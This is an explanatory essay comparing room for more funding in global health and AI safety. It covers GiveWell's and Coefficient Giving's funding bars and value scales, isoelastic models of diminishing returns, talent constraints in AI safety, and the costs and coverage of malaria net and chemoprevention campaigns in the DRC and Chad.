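# Room for more funding in global health and in talent-constrained AI safety

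## What room for more funding means in the two fields

Room for more funding is the amount of additional money that an organisation or a field could use at or above a stated level of value. Donors ask about it because a charity with an excellent record may have little use for more money. The question matters for global health and AI safety, which compete for many of the same philanthropic dollars. Global health here means preventing disease and early death in poor countries with cheap measures such as bed nets and vaccines. AI safety is the effort to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing large-scale harm.

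Whether global health has more room for funding than AI safety depends on what counts as a good use of a dollar and how long a donor is willing to wait. One simple view is that health programmes can take far more money at a nearly steady value per dollar, since a programme that works in one district can expand into the next. On this view, more money would add little to AI safety for now because the field is short of people, especially experienced ones.

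### Marginal and average value

Suppose a charity spends $3 million a year on bed nets (the numbers are invented). The first million goes to the districts with the most malaria and prevents 300 deaths, the second million prevents 200, and the third 100. The average is 200 deaths prevented per million dollars. A fourth million would go to districts with even less malaria, where it might prevent 50. Marginal value, the good done by the next dollar, is therefore a quarter of the average. If a rival charity has prevented an average of 150 deaths per million dollars but would prevent 120 with its next million, a new donor should choose the rival, even though its average is lower.

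GiveWell, a nonprofit that looks for the most cost-effective health programmes in poor countries, has long warned donors that a successful programme may depend on skilled labour or political support as well as money. GiveWell judged that Smile Train, a charity that pays for cleft surgery, was short of surgeons rather than funds. After the 2011 earthquake in Japan, GiveWell concluded that the relief effort had no room for more funding, because the Japanese government could afford the best response possible. Haiti's earthquake a year earlier was harder to judge. Needs were dire, but many of the worst obstacles were logistical, and extra money might not have removed them.

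Restricting a gift to a good programme does not ensure that the programme grows, because a charity that cannot expand it can spend the gift there and move its own unrestricted money elsewhere. Room for more funding also changes quickly as other donors give. In late 2009 GiveWell thought VillageReach, a health logistics charity, could use several million dollars over six years. By early 2011 the charity had met its short-term need and had room for about $1.4 million more over the following several years.

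### The funding bar

A funding bar is the lowest estimated cost-effectiveness at which a funder will make a grant. GiveWell (2021) defines its room for more funding as the sum of the opportunities it has found that meet such a bar. In its hypothetical example, a year's search turns up three grants. Two are for malaria medicine, $5 million in Chad and $5 million in Burkina Faso, both at "8x", meaning they do eight times as much good per dollar as a fixed benchmark. The third is $20 million for cash transfers in Nigeria at 1x. Room for more funding is $10 million if the bar is 8x, $30 million if it is 1x, and zero if it is 10x, even though the three programmes are the same in each case.

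The claim that "this field has room for another billion dollars" means little unless the speaker names the level of value that the spending must reach. Two people who agree on all the facts can still disagree about the claim because they have different levels in mind. GiveWell (2026) lowers its bar when it expects more money and raises it when it expects less. The bar has been 6x since May 2026.

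The definition counts only opportunities that somebody has found, so room for more funding depends partly on research staff. In 2021 GiveWell thought the biggest obstacle to finding more room at its then-current bar was its own limited research capacity, not a lack of good programmes.

### Who decides where the money goes

GiveWell and Good Ventures come up often in both fields. GiveWell investigates health and poverty programmes, makes grants from the funds it manages, and recommends other grants to donors who keep control of their own money. It has tens of thousands of donors (GiveWell 2026). Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, supplies money and has a say in how fast to spend it.

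Coefficient Giving makes most of the funding decisions for Good Ventures, its largest funder. Coefficient Giving's staff select causes, set funding bars, investigate grants and advise other wealthy donors. The organization began as a partnership between GiveWell and Good Ventures and took the name Open Philanthropy, which it used until November 2025 (Coefficient Giving, 2025). Older documents use that name.

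GiveWell and Coefficient now have separate money, staff and boards, and each decides how to allocate its own resources, as GiveWell (2017) explains on a page it has since updated. But they remain closely tied. Tuna chairs Coefficient and sits on GiveWell's board, and GiveWell's chief executive, Elie Hassenfeld, sits on Coefficient's. Coefficient also funds GiveWell's recommendations. In December 2025 it committed $175 million for 2026, and in July 2026 it raised the figure to $1 billion. A large part of the spending in both fields therefore comes from one foundation's fortune.

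### Two units of cost-effectiveness

GiveWell expresses value as a multiple of a benchmark, 1x, which it now calculates as the good done per dollar by raising the consumption of someone who lives on $2.15 a day, adjusted for local prices. Doubling that person's consumption counts as one unit of value. The benchmark is about 0.003 units per dollar, or one doubling for roughly $330, so a programme at 6x produces the same value for about $55.

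Until November 2025, GiveWell called these figures multiples of "cash", after the transfers that the charity GiveDirectly makes to poor households. New research led GiveWell to rate GiveDirectly's main programme three to four times higher than before, so it stopped defining the figures by cash transfers but kept the old scale. An 8x from 2021 means about the same as an 8x today, but cash transfers themselves now rate 3x to 4x.

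Coefficient uses a richer person as its baseline. In the framework that Open Philanthropy set out in 2021, 1x is the value of giving a dollar to someone with an income of $50,000 a year. The framework assumes that wellbeing rises with the logarithm of income, so a 1% raise is worth the same to everyone, and a dollar is worth 100 times as much to someone with a hundredth of the income. Open Philanthropy's *GiveWell’s Top Charities Are (Increasingly) Hard to Beat* had already applied this assumption to cash transfers. The average American income was about $34,000, compared with roughly $290 for GiveDirectly's recipients. After overhead, the money that doubles one American's income for a year therefore doubles the incomes of about 106 recipients, which makes cash transfers to the very poor worth roughly 100x.

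Coefficient Giving values a year of healthy life at $100,000, so a grant that secures such a year for $100 returns 1,000 times its cost, or 1,000x. The valuation is a judgement, and Coefficient (then Open Philanthropy) conceded that any final choice would be fairly arbitrary when it doubled the figure from $50,000 in 2021. It did so partly because a survey of families in rural Kenya and Ghana implied that they valued an extra year of life at 2.1 to 3.8 years of income. In July 2026, Coefficient announced in *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026) that it was cutting its health and wellbeing bar from about 2,000x to about 1,000x. It will now pay up to about $100 for a healthy year, up from about $50.

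The conversion between the two scales is approximate. Coefficient Giving's *Allocating $175M to GiveWell's Recommendations for 2026* (2025) equates 9x on GiveWell's scale with roughly 2,000x on Coefficient's, which puts 1,000x at about 4.5x. By the same conversion, GiveWell's 6x bar is about 1,300x, or a healthy year for about $75. The scales differ partly for moral reasons, since Coefficient gives health 25% more weight relative to income than GiveWell does. The rest of the difference comes from how the two staffs interpret evidence. When they scored each other's grants in 2025, they nearly agreed about GiveWell's, but Coefficient's framework gave Coefficient's riskier policy and research grants values roughly three times as high as GiveWell's framework did. Coefficient weighted the two views equally and used a correction of 1.6. Giving either view more weight would noticeably change the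 conversion rate.

The rate is rough, but donors still use it to decide where to give. A donor who funds two programmes with different bars can do more good without spending more by moving money to the one with the higher bar. Coefficient Giving cites this as its main reason for sending so much of its faster spending to GiveWell's recommendations. Neither organisation takes the numbers literally. GiveWell calls its own "extremely rough" and also considers factors the models leave out, such as an organisation's track record.

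No such scale covers AI safety. Open Philanthropy confined its unit to human health and wellbeing; for work on the far future, it divided money among different sets of values and did not try to rank every grant in a single framework. AI safety grants still have to clear a bar, as an exchange from May 2026 shows. Muehlhauser's *AI Safety Is Extremely Bottlenecked on Grantmakers* (2026), a call for job applicants at Coefficient, warned that a shortage of staff was leaving millions of dollars idle. A commenter who had done temporary grantmaking for another fund replied by naming five organisations that could absorb an extra $10 million and do some good with it. Muehlhauser answered that a group may perform well and still have a funding gap because it wants money from other funders, because it is waiting for someone at Coefficient to look at its plans, or because its extra spending would be useful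 but fall below Coefficient's bar for returns. The commenter was counting every use with positive value, while Muehlhauser was counting only those above a bar, which he did not quantify.

### What AI safety money pays for

AI safety work includes technical research, policy work and field-building. Technical research develops methods for making AI systems behave as their developers intend, testing what they can do, and limiting the damage if they misbehave. Policy work ranges from legal research and technical standards to lobbying. Field-building recruits and supports people for this work through fellowships, career advice and events. Organisations in all three areas also need managers and operations staff, and their funders need grantmakers to find, investigate and recommend grants.

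A bed net programme can count the households it reaches and use trial evidence to estimate how many deaths it prevents. The value of an AI safety research grant is harder to estimate because it depends mostly on who does the research and whether it changes what AI developers or governments do, which a funder may not learn for years.

GiveWell's grants and philanthropy for AI safety are now similar in size, each on the order of $1 billion a year. GiveWell expects its grants to exceed $1 billion in 2026, up from $418 million committed in 2025, according to its *Help Us Respond to Enormous Global Needs* and other autumn posts. The funders in Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) gave about $0.57 billion in 2025 and expect to give about $1.85 billion in 2026, with some double counting. Coefficient accounts for more than half of both totals, though its 2026 figure may include some work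 on other catastrophic risks. The comparison is a little misleading because GiveWell is one grantmaker in a field where governments and bodies such as the Global Fund pay for far more, while Manifund's list includes most of the large private donors to AI safety.

### How far a shortage of people limits each field

Coefficient Giving, which funds both fields, supports both halves of the simple claim. It expects the value of an extra dollar to fall more slowly in GiveWell's portfolio than in its own health and wellbeing work, partly because GiveWell has many other funders and partly because health services are easier to scale than advocacy or scientific research. That comparison doesn't cover AI safety, although much AI safety work is advocacy or research. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, from September 2026, reports more promising AI projects than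 people to work on them, and names staff time as the main limit on Coefficient Giving's impact.

The evidence that AI safety is short of talent calls for some caution, because much of it comes from organisations that are trying to hire. Żurek's *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a survey of three years of public writing, drew heavily on a handful of these organisations and found almost nothing public on hiring needs in policy organisations. The shortage Żurek describes is also uneven. Fellowships produce many young technical researchers, but it is hard to find senior researchers who could supervise them, or experienced operations staff.

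The growth in funding is also evidence against a hard ceiling on how much money AI safety can use. Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and it is on track for more than $1 billion in 2026, about six times the 2024 figure. But these totals don't show whether the last $100 million committed does as much good as the first. Some of the increase pays for computing power and higher salaries, and some of the grants cover several years.

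"Talent-constrained" is therefore a matter of degree. It describes a field limited more by the supply of suitable people than by money, so extra money alone adds little for now. The constraint also depends on the time frame. A grant made this month cannot produce a mentor with ten years' experience, but it can pay to train someone who will later become one, or fund a salary that draws an experienced engineer out of a company.

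A shortage of skilled people also limits some health work. Smile Train could not use money to get more surgeons on short notice. GiveWell grew from 10 researchers in 2017 to 22 in 2021, when its own capacity was limiting its grants. It has more than doubled its research team again since the start of 2025. Coefficient gives nearly the same reason for spending faster in both fields. It says organisations need time to plan, hire and expand, so funding them now prepares them to use the larger sums Coefficient expects later.

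## How the value of an extra dollar falls as spending grows

Funders who pick the best opportunities first get less from each additional dollar as their budgets grow. How quickly this return falls determines how much more money a field can take before the return reaches a funder's minimum. The usual formula for this decline has two parameters and is easy to work with, but it omits fixed costs and the time needed to train people.

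### The isoelastic formula

Let x be the total spent on a cause in a year, and v the marginal value at that level of spending. The formula is

v = k·x^(−η)

The constant k sets the overall level of value, and η (eta) is the curvature. Economists call the relation isoelastic because a 1% rise in spending lowers marginal value by about η%, whether the field spends $1 million or $1 billion. Multiplying spending by s multiplies marginal value by s^(−η).

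| Curvature | Marginal value after spending doubles | After spending grows tenfold | Rise in spending that halves marginal value |
|---|---|---|---|
| η = 0.375 | 77% of the original | 42% | 6.3 times |
| η = 1 | 50% | 10% | 2 times |
| η = 2 | 25% | 1% | 1.4 times |

Doubling spending cuts marginal value by about 23% when η is 0.375, by half when η is 1 and by three quarters when η is 2. The last column is the most relevant to room for more funding. If a funder halves its bar, a field with η = 0.375 can absorb more than six times as much money, while a field with η = 2 can absorb only about 40% more. Small changes in the bar also have a larger effect when η is low. Raising the bar by 10% removes about 22% of the qualifying spending when η is 0.375, but only 5% when η is 2.

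The case η = 1 is called logarithmic returns because total value grows with the logarithm of spending. Every doubling adds the same amount of good, so going from $100 million to $200 million adds as much as going from $10 million to $20 million. When η is above 1, each doubling adds less than the one before, and total value approaches a ceiling. At η = 2, even unlimited additional spending would add only as much good as spending the field's current budget once more, if each of those dollars did as much good as an extra dollar does today.

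When η is below 1, average value is 1/(1 − η) times marginal value. At η = 0.375 the ratio is 1.6, so a donor who uses a field's average result to estimate what the next dollar will do overstates it by 60%.

The x in the formula is total spending by all donors, so marginal value falls more slowly as one donor gives more if that donor is one of many. In 2023 Open Philanthropy was committing $100 million a year to GiveWell's recommendations, and GiveWell's median projection for funding from other sources in 2024 was $421 million. Doubling the $100 million would have raised the total by a fifth and lowered marginal value by about 6%, using η = 0.375. Open Philanthropy supplied a much larger share of the money in farm animal welfare, so doubling its grants there would have raised the total by a much larger percentage. AI safety is closer to farm animal welfare, since Coefficient provides more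 than half of the field's known philanthropic funding.

### Where the estimates of curvature come from

The figure of 0.375 comes from Open Philanthropy's work in 2021. By then, it expected future funding for GiveWell's recommendations to be about twice what it had expected in 2019, and it used the formula to estimate that the doubling would lower the value of the last dollar by 23%. The estimate came from fitting curves to GiveWell's projections of the grants it would find. GiveWell was quite unsure of those projections and didn't want to defend them independently.

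GiveWell's figures allow a rough check of the formula. In 2020 GiveWell found about $210 million of opportunities at 10x or better. With η = 0.375, the formula predicts about $380 million at 8x or better, close to the roughly $400 million GiveWell expected for 2021. This is weak evidence for the formula, because GiveWell had only recently begun to look for grants between 8x and 10x and could expect to find more of them.

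Open Philanthropy had no such fit for research and advocacy. Its prior, the belief it held before seeing the data, was that returns are closer to logarithmic because this work depends more on people. It repeated the point in 2023, but both statements concern its health and wellbeing grants, so applying η = 1 to AI safety is an extrapolation.

The constant k can change as well as x. In 2022 Open Philanthropy had expected GiveWell to find about $430 million of opportunities at 8x or better, and GiveWell was on track to find at least $600 million (Berger and Favaloro 2022, *Update on Our Planned Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommended Charities in 2022*). If the curvature stays the same, that difference raises the value of the last dollar at any given level of spending by about 13%. Anyone who estimates η by comparing two years has to separate changes in k from movement along the curve.

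### From a list of opportunities to a curve

The formula follows from a simple assumption about how good the available opportunities are. Suppose a funder lists all of them, and let E(v) be the total money that opportunities with a cost-effectiveness of at least v can absorb. If cost-effectiveness follows a Pareto distribution, which has many mediocre cases and a long tail of exceptional ones, then

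E(v) = C·v^(−α)

where C is a constant and α, the tail exponent, determines how quickly opportunities thin out towards the top. A funder who works down the list from the best reaches cost-effectiveness v after spending x = C·v^(−α). Solving for v gives

v = C^(1/α)·x^(−1/α)

This is the isoelastic formula with k = C^(1/α) and η = 1/α. An η of 0.375 corresponds to an α of about 2.7, an η of 1 (logarithmic returns) to an α of 1, and an η of 2 to an α of 0.5.

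A field in which a few projects are much better than the rest has a small α and so a steep curve. Its best grants may be excellent, but a funder soon runs out of them. A field with a large α has many opportunities of similar quality, such as malaria programs in districts with slightly different malaria rates.

The derivation assumes that the funder knows the ranking and follows it. A funder who ranks badly gets less from the early money and leaves some of the best projects for later, so the curve starts lower and falls more slowly. The formula also can't hold down to zero spending, because when η is 1 or more, it gives infinite total value for the first dollars.

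In an essay for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Owen Cotton-Barratt derived logarithmic returns to research spending from assumptions about the problems being studied. For example, a field might have ten problems that cost $1 million each to solve, ten that cost $10 million each and ten that cost $100 million each, all equally valuable. The first group costs $10 million in total, the second $100 million and the third $1 billion, so each tenfold increase in spending buys ten more solutions. The argument requires difficulty to be spread fairly evenly over several orders of magnitude and to have little to do with benefit. It does not apply to fields where one discovery is worth far more than all the others.

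Returns can be roughly logarithmic even if researchers don't choose problems perfectly. Cotton-Barratt also modelled researchers who know nothing about the problems and divide their effort equally among all of them. With 100 problems, each 5% harder than the last, doubling resources from 1,000 to 2,000 units lowered marginal value by a factor of 1.4, compared with 2 under logarithmic returns. With 200 problems the factor was 1.9. Cotton-Barratt suspected that the gap was mostly an artefact of the model running out of problems, since real fields tend to find new questions as they grow. The logarithmic approximation is least reliable near the beginning and end of a field, which is a reason for caution in applying it to one as young as AI safety.

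A popular way of comparing causes by their importance, tractability and neglectedness also relies on logarithmic returns. *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* explains that tractability in this method means the share of a problem that doubling resources would solve, and that this share is treated as similar for each doubling. The importance of neglectedness depends heavily on this assumption. If two otherwise identical fields differ tenfold in funding, the next dollar is worth ten times as much in the smaller one when η is 1, but only 2.4 times as much when η is 0.375.

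### Fixed costs and many small causes

Spending often comes in lumps. Suppose a training programme needs $1 million a year for staff and premises before it can admit anyone, and $50,000 for each trainee after that. The first $1 million pays for no trainees, and the second pays for 20. Returns to extra spending therefore rise before they fall, and a field made up of such projects has a stepped returns curve.

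Returns to research can be even lumpier. *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty* uses a simplified model in which a problem is completely solved once the resources spent on it reach a threshold. Cotton-Barratt argues that because nobody knows the threshold in advance, expected benefits often rise roughly logarithmically with resources, even though actual benefits arrive all at once.

Uncertainty about other donors also smooths the steps. Suppose a project achieves nothing until it has raised $10 million, and a donor gives $1 million without knowing what others will give. If the other donors' total is equally likely to fall anywhere between zero and $10 million, the gift has a one-in-ten chance of completing the project. Its expected value is therefore a tenth of the project's value, so each dollar is worth the project's average value per dollar. A donor who knows that the project is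 $500,000 short, or that nobody else is interested, should use that knowledge instead of the average.

The value of an extra dollar falls when a funder moves from the best state for a program to the next best, but it may not fall within a single grant. For example, a funder considering a $5 million grant to promote vaccination in one Nigerian state must decide whether to fund all of it or none, and the last dollar may do as much good as the first.

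The combined curve for many small causes is usually flatter than the curve for any one of them. For example, a donor might give cash to three households with incomes of $200, $300 and $400 a year, where an extra dollar is worth 1/income to each, as in the logarithmic framework that Open Philanthropy uses. The first $100 goes to the poorest household and raises its income to $300, so the next dollar is worth 1/300. This value halves to 1/600 when all three households reach $600, which takes $900 in total. Spending has then grown ninefold, which corresponds to an η of about 0.3. If the donor could help only the poorest household, the value would halve after spending grew fourfold, from $100 to $400, and η would be 0.5.

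Malaria programmes can spread in the same way, since money can pay to improve coverage in one region or to start work in another. The effect is weaker when parts of a field compete for the same scarce input. A second line of AI safety research adds little room for funding if it needs the same few senior researchers as the first.

### When experienced staff are the scarce input

The formula so far treats money as the only input. A simple production function adds a second:

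Q = M·S / (M + S)

Here M is money in millions of dollars, S is the number of experienced people and Q is useful output. If money is plentiful and people are few, Q is close to S, and more money adds almost nothing to it. The value of the next $1 million is S²/(M + S)².

Suppose a field starts with $100 million and 100 experienced people, and its funding then doubles. The numbers are invented.

| Situation | Money | Experienced people | Output | Value of the next $1 million |
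|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | $100 million | 100 | 50 | 0.25 |
| Funding doubles, same staff | $200 million | 100 | 67 | 0.11 |
| Later, staff up by half | $200 million | 150 | 86 | 0.18 |
| Later still, staff doubled | $200 million | 200 | 100 | 0.25 |

With staff held fixed, doubling spending from $100 million to $200 million cuts marginal value by 56%, an η of about 1.2. This short-run curve gets steeper as spending grows relative to staff, and a second doubling, to $400 million, would cut the remaining marginal value by 64%. Once staff has grown by half, marginal value at $200 million is only 27% below its starting level, an η of about 0.4. If staff doubles too, marginal value returns to that starting level.

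The long-run curve is therefore flatter, but the last row is too optimistic as a forecast. It counts every unit of output as equally valuable, even though a growing field moves on to less promising projects, and it leaves out the cost of training.

Under the same function, experienced people become more valuable as funding outgrows staff. The output added by one more experienced person equals that of an extra $1 million at the start, and of an extra $4 million after funding doubles with the same staff. When the value of extra dollars falls steeply in the short run, a donor may therefore do best by funding whatever increases the supply of experienced people, even if the results take years.

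Berger and Favaloro illustrate the same contrast with two hypothetical malaria charities. One distributes bed nets, and its returns might fall from 1,100x on Open Philanthropy's scale for the first $10 million to 1,000x for the next. The other looks for new treatments, and its returns might fall from 2,000x to 500x because the specialists it would need to hire may not be on the job market. Since both charities work on malaria, the difference comes from the kind of work they do.

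How fast spending grows also matters for a whole portfolio. Open Philanthropy wrote in 2022 that if it tried to quadruple its planned spending in 2023, it would probably need a much lower funding bar for that year. Quadrupling over a decade would lower the bar less, because there would be time to build a strategy around the larger sum. But Open Philanthropy's main model assumed the same curve of diminishing returns however fast spending grew.

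In global health too, the value of an extra dollar falls faster in the short run. GiveWell planned to carry about $110 million, a fifth of the funds it expected to raise in 2021, into the next year (Berger, 2021, *2021 Allocation to GiveWell Top Charities*). It could have spent the money immediately, but it expected to find much more cost-effective opportunities over the next few years. Some grants aim to create better opportunities for later spending. In 2022 Open Philanthropy gave the charity Evidence Action $14 million to develop programmes that had no clear organisation to run them, and GiveWell expected this to open up about $40 million a year of new cost-effective opportunities by 2025.

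### The rule of equalising marginal returns

A donor choosing among several causes does the most good when the last dollar achieves the same in each. Moving money to a programme where the last dollar achieves more helps only until the gap closes, because each move narrows it. *Philanthropic Cause Prioritization* (Oehlsen 2024), in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*, describes how Open Philanthropy applied this rule to global health and wellbeing.

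Oehlsen gives the example of a funder choosing between malaria in sub-Saharan Africa and childhood cancer in the United States. Malaria killed about 387,000 people under 20 in sub-Saharan Africa in 2019, while cancers and other tumours killed about 7,420 in all high-income countries. A year of seasonal preventive malaria medicine costs $5 to $6.50 per child. The funder would spend only on malaria until the next dollar there saved no more children than a dollar spent on cancer. After that it would fund both, though no existing philanthropy is rich enough to reach that point.

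When two causes compete for new money, the one whose returns diminish more slowly should get most of it. Suppose a donor spends $100 million on health delivery, with η = 0.375, and $100 million on research, with η = 1, and the last dollar is worth the same in both. If the donor's budget then doubles to $400 million, the last dollar is again worth the same in both when health gets about $257 million and research about $143 million, though it does only about 70% as much good as before. Health therefore gets nearly four fifths of the increase. The same reasoning applies to cuts. When its assets fell by about 40% in 2022, Open Philanthropy concluded that, other things equal, its giving to GiveWell's recommendations should fall by more than that proportion and its giving to less scalable areas by less.

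Small errors in the split cost little, because the loss is roughly the misallocated amount times half the gap in marginal value, and that gap is small near the best split. Dividing the $400 million evenly would misallocate $57 million, but the loss would equal only about $12 million of spending at the new margin. For its 2022 allocation to GiveWell, Open Philanthropy estimated that giving $100 million too much or too little would do about as much damage as wasting $5 million.

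The rule also applies across years, after allowing for investment returns. At 7% a year, $1 million invested in 2022 becomes about $2 million in 2032, so a $1 million grant in 2022 has to do as much good as a $2 million grant in 2032. In practice, nobody can rank decades of future grants. Oehlsen describes a simpler procedure, in which Open Philanthropy saves any money it cannot spend on grants above its bar and gradually lowers the bar if it consistently finds too few grants.

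Oehlsen bases the approach on four claims. First, much of the world's suffering is cheap to prevent, and a large part of it is early death, illness and poverty among the global poor. Second, the costs and results of programmes against these problems are similar enough to compare. Third, a funder choosing between programmes with similar benefits should prefer the one that achieves more per dollar. Fourth, most causes have diminishing returns, especially to money from a single source.

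The last claim fails where fixed costs are large. If two projects each need $10 million to start, a donor who gives each $5 million equalises their marginal returns but achieves nothing, because neither can start. Oehlsen also warns that the method may overrate marginal improvements and underrate the chance of transformative change, for example from basic science whose path to impact nobody can trace.

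The second claim is the hardest to extend to AI safety, since the two fields have no common unit of benefit. A donor who wants to equalise returns between bed nets and AI safety research must first decide how many lives saved now a given reduction in the risk of an AI catastrophe is worth, and can't get that number from a returns curve.

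## How health programmes turn more money into more coverage

A health delivery programme takes a standard product, such as a bed net or a course of medicine, to as many people as its budget allows. For example, in May 2026 GiveWell approved its largest grant so far, $276 million for the Against Malaria Foundation (AMF), a charity that buys insecticide-treated nets. The grant is meant to help cover almost all of the Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC) between 2027 and 2029. Coefficient Giving (2026) is providing $212 million of it, and GiveWell the rest.

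### Estimating the gap

Before anyone orders nets, AMF and its partners work out how many people would otherwise go without. The Global Fund, the world's largest source of money for malaria, and the US government seemed likely to provide about $137 million for the DRC, enough for 31 million nets. That would have left 16 of the country's 26 provinces, with 74 million people, without a campaign, according to AMF's estimate in GiveWell's *Against Malaria Foundation — ITN Campaigns in DRC in 2027-2029 (May 2026)* (2026). The Global Fund could not fill the gap alone because it gives no country more than 10% of its malaria money (GiveWell, *The Research behind Our $276 Million Grant for Malaria Nets in DRC*). Cuts to foreign aid have widened such gaps.

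The next step is to estimate what the nets would achieve. GiveWell's *Against Malaria Foundation — Support for ITN Campaigns*, an account of a $96 million grant from December 2024, does this for $1 million spent in Nigeria.

| Step | Best guess |
|---|---|
| Cost per child under five reached | $20.20 |
| Children under five reached | 49,500 |
| Share who would have slept under a net anyway | 22% |
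| Additional children protected | 38,500 |
| Years of protection | 1.2 |
| Yearly risk of dying from malaria | 0.68% |
| Reduction in that risk | 55% |
| Deaths of young children prevented | about 170 |

A net costs less than $5 to buy and deliver. Reaching one young child costs about $20 because older people sleep under most of the nets and some nets go unused. Preventing the 170 deaths costs about $5,900 per death, and the estimate falls to about $4,300 per life saved once GiveWell counts older children and adults and makes several other adjustments.

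Because the calculation multiplies these figures together, a campaign in a region with half the malaria risk prevents half as many deaths per dollar, even if it runs equally well. The risk is also the least certain figure. Across GiveWell's plausible range for Nigeria, 0.34% to 1.02%, the result varies from 7x to 22x. For Chad, estimates from two international models of the share of child deaths caused by malaria differ by more than a factor of two.

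GiveWell also asks whether another funder would have paid. For Chad, it put the chance of this at 25% but reduced its estimate by only 16%, because the Global Fund would spend any money it withdrew on something else, and GiveWell rates the Global Fund's average programme at about 5x.

### Buying the nets and agreeing who delivers them

The DRC budget follows the steps of the programme.

| What the money pays for | Approximate cost |
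|---|---|
| 80 million nets for a first campaign in every province | $180 million |
| Distribution in about eight provinces | $35 million |
| Household surveys to check coverage | $9 million |
| A second campaign in five provinces, with 12 million nets | $54 million |

The items do not add up exactly to $276 million because of rounding and because an earlier grant covers $9 million of the nets. At these prices, a net costs about $2.25 before delivery.

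AMF relies on other organisations to deliver the nets, because it has about 15 staff and generally employs nobody in the countries where it works. The national malaria programme coordinates each campaign, and SANRU, a health organisation, is likely to carry it out in most of the DRC's provinces. The Global Fund will probably pay about $115 million towards distribution, mostly in the 18 or so provinces that AMF will not manage.

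GiveWell expects that, without the grant, the Global Fund would have spent the same $115 million on both buying and delivering nets. The grant therefore buys 92 million nets but increases the number that people receive by only about 46 million. The $276 million works out to $3 per net bought and about $6 per additional net received.

Money for one step can also go unused if nobody pays for the next. In December 2024 GiveWell set aside about $10 million for 4.4 million nets in Ituri, a province in the north-east of the DRC, on the condition that someone else paid for delivery. The Global Fund's DRC team doubted that it would find the money. In August 2025 GiveWell gave AMF another $9.6 million to run the delivery campaign, which roughly doubled GiveWell's cost of covering the province.

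### Running the campaign and measuring coverage

In seasonal malaria chemoprevention (SMC), health workers give young children a course of antimalarial drugs each month during the rainy season, usually for four or five months. Before the first round, planners estimate how much medicine each health facility's area needs, print forms, hire vehicles and train community distributors, as GiveWell's *Short-Term SMC Campaign Gaps* describes. They also visit communities to explain the campaign. The distributors then go door to door, give each child the first dose, and leave two more for a parent to give on the following days.

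Most of the money pays for this work, not the drugs. In 2025 GiveWell recommended $10.4 million for Malaria Consortium, a charity that runs such campaigns, to expand in Chad. Delivery takes 56% of the two-year budget, staff costs take 10%, and medicines, other supplies and freight together take 27%, according to GiveWell's *Malaria Consortium — SMC Expansion in Chad (June 2025)* (2025). These shares exclude a 12% management fee.

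After a campaign, surveyors visit a sample of households to find out how many people it reached. In Chad, Malaria Consortium's surveys found average coverage of 87% to 94% between 2018 and 2024, except for 69% in 2019. These figures depend partly on parents remembering and truthfully reporting whether they gave the later doses. GiveWell has therefore paid for an independent survey of about 1,500 households in Burkina Faso, in which researchers will test children's blood for the drugs.

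Mosquito nets protect people only once they are hung, and GiveWell estimates that people hang only about 63% of the nets from the mass campaigns it funds. GiveWell is looking for ways to raise that share, which would increase coverage without buying more nets. In small pilots in Nigeria and Uganda, researchers found some evidence that people preferred soft, coloured nets to white ones, but they do not yet know whether supplying soft, coloured nets would increase use.

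Before it approved the DRC grant, GiveWell also checked whether earlier campaigns there had saved lives. Provinces had distributed nets at different times, so GiveWell compared nearby households on opposite sides of provincial borders where only one side had received nets recently. Malaria infections and child deaths were lower where nets were newer. This result made GiveWell confident enough to include provinces closer to its funding bar, which increased how much money the programme could use. GiveWell has hired an independent researcher to replicate the analysis.

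### Where additional money goes

A programme with more money can protect people better where it already works, move into new places, or add new kinds of treatment.

The second round of campaigns in the DRC is meant to improve protection in places that already receive nets. Soon after a campaign, more than 80% of infants sleep under a net, but the share falls to about 50% after two years and about 20% after three. AMF plans to return to up to five provinces after 24 months instead of the usual 30. Some households will still have a usable net by then, so a new one will add less protection than it would for a household with none. AMF proposed provinces with some of the country's highest rates of childhood malaria, where even a partial gain can be worth the cost.

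When health programmes expand to new places, the risk there is usually lower. In Kasaï-Oriental, a DRC province, officials rank health zones by malaria burden, access to care and other factors. AMF had already bought nets for the highest-priority zones, with about 37% of the population, when GiveWell paid for the next two priority groups in 2024. The 2026 grant leaves out about a third of Kinshasa, the capital, and half of Nord Kivu, where some areas are too high in altitude for much malaria. Differences between countries are larger. GiveWell puts the yearly risk of a young child dying from malaria at 0.88% in the DRC and 0.25% in Zambia. All else equal, a net in the DRC would prevent about three and a half times as many deaths as one in Zambia.

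New places can also cost more or have lower coverage at first. In the 31 districts that Malaria Consortium is adding in Chad, GiveWell expects the medicine to reach 77% of children in 2026 and 82% in 2027, compared with 87% in the 12 existing districts. In GiveWell's 2025 estimates for several countries, a full season of treatment cost $4.52 per child in Cameroon, where the campaign covered about 2.2 million children, and $17.15 in Côte d'Ivoire, where it covered about 100,000. But growth can also lower costs, and it helped cut Malaria Consortium's cost for each monthly round in Chad from $2.35 per child in 2020 to $1.36 in 2023.

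In some places the drugs may not work well enough. Malaria parasites in eastern and southern Africa are resistant to one of the two medicines in the standard seasonal course. GiveWell is funding a trial of three drugs, alone and in combination, with about 7,000 children in Malawi. Much of that region would stay outside the programme without good results, which could extend it to millions more children.

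The third use of money is a different programme. Coefficient Giving describes three recent grants that GiveWell recommended:

- Fortify Health received $10.2 million to add iron to wheat flour sold in India. The programme should reach about 30 million people a year at $0.17 each, or roughly $5 million a year. It reduces anaemia, so the benefit per person is much smaller than for a child who escapes a fatal disease.
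- The Clinton Health Access Initiative received $6.1 million to send vaccination teams to communities in the DRC where children have had few or no routine vaccines. GiveWell estimates that about one in 13 unvaccinated children in the provinces where it funds such work dies of a vaccine-preventable disease before the age of five. But these families often live far from clinics, and each visit takes staff time and transport.
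- Helen Keller International received $6.3 million to give infants in Burkina Faso the antibiotic azithromycin twice a year. In a large randomised trial, mass treatment lowered child mortality by roughly 14%. Costs are low because the workers are already visiting to deliver vitamin A, an advantage that the programme would lose in places without such campaigns.

The three grants add up to $22.6 million, less than a tenth of the DRC net grant. A funder that relies on new programmes to spend large sums needs many of them, and someone has to investigate each one. GiveWell evaluated more than 100 proposals for its latest group of vaccination programmes and funded 11.

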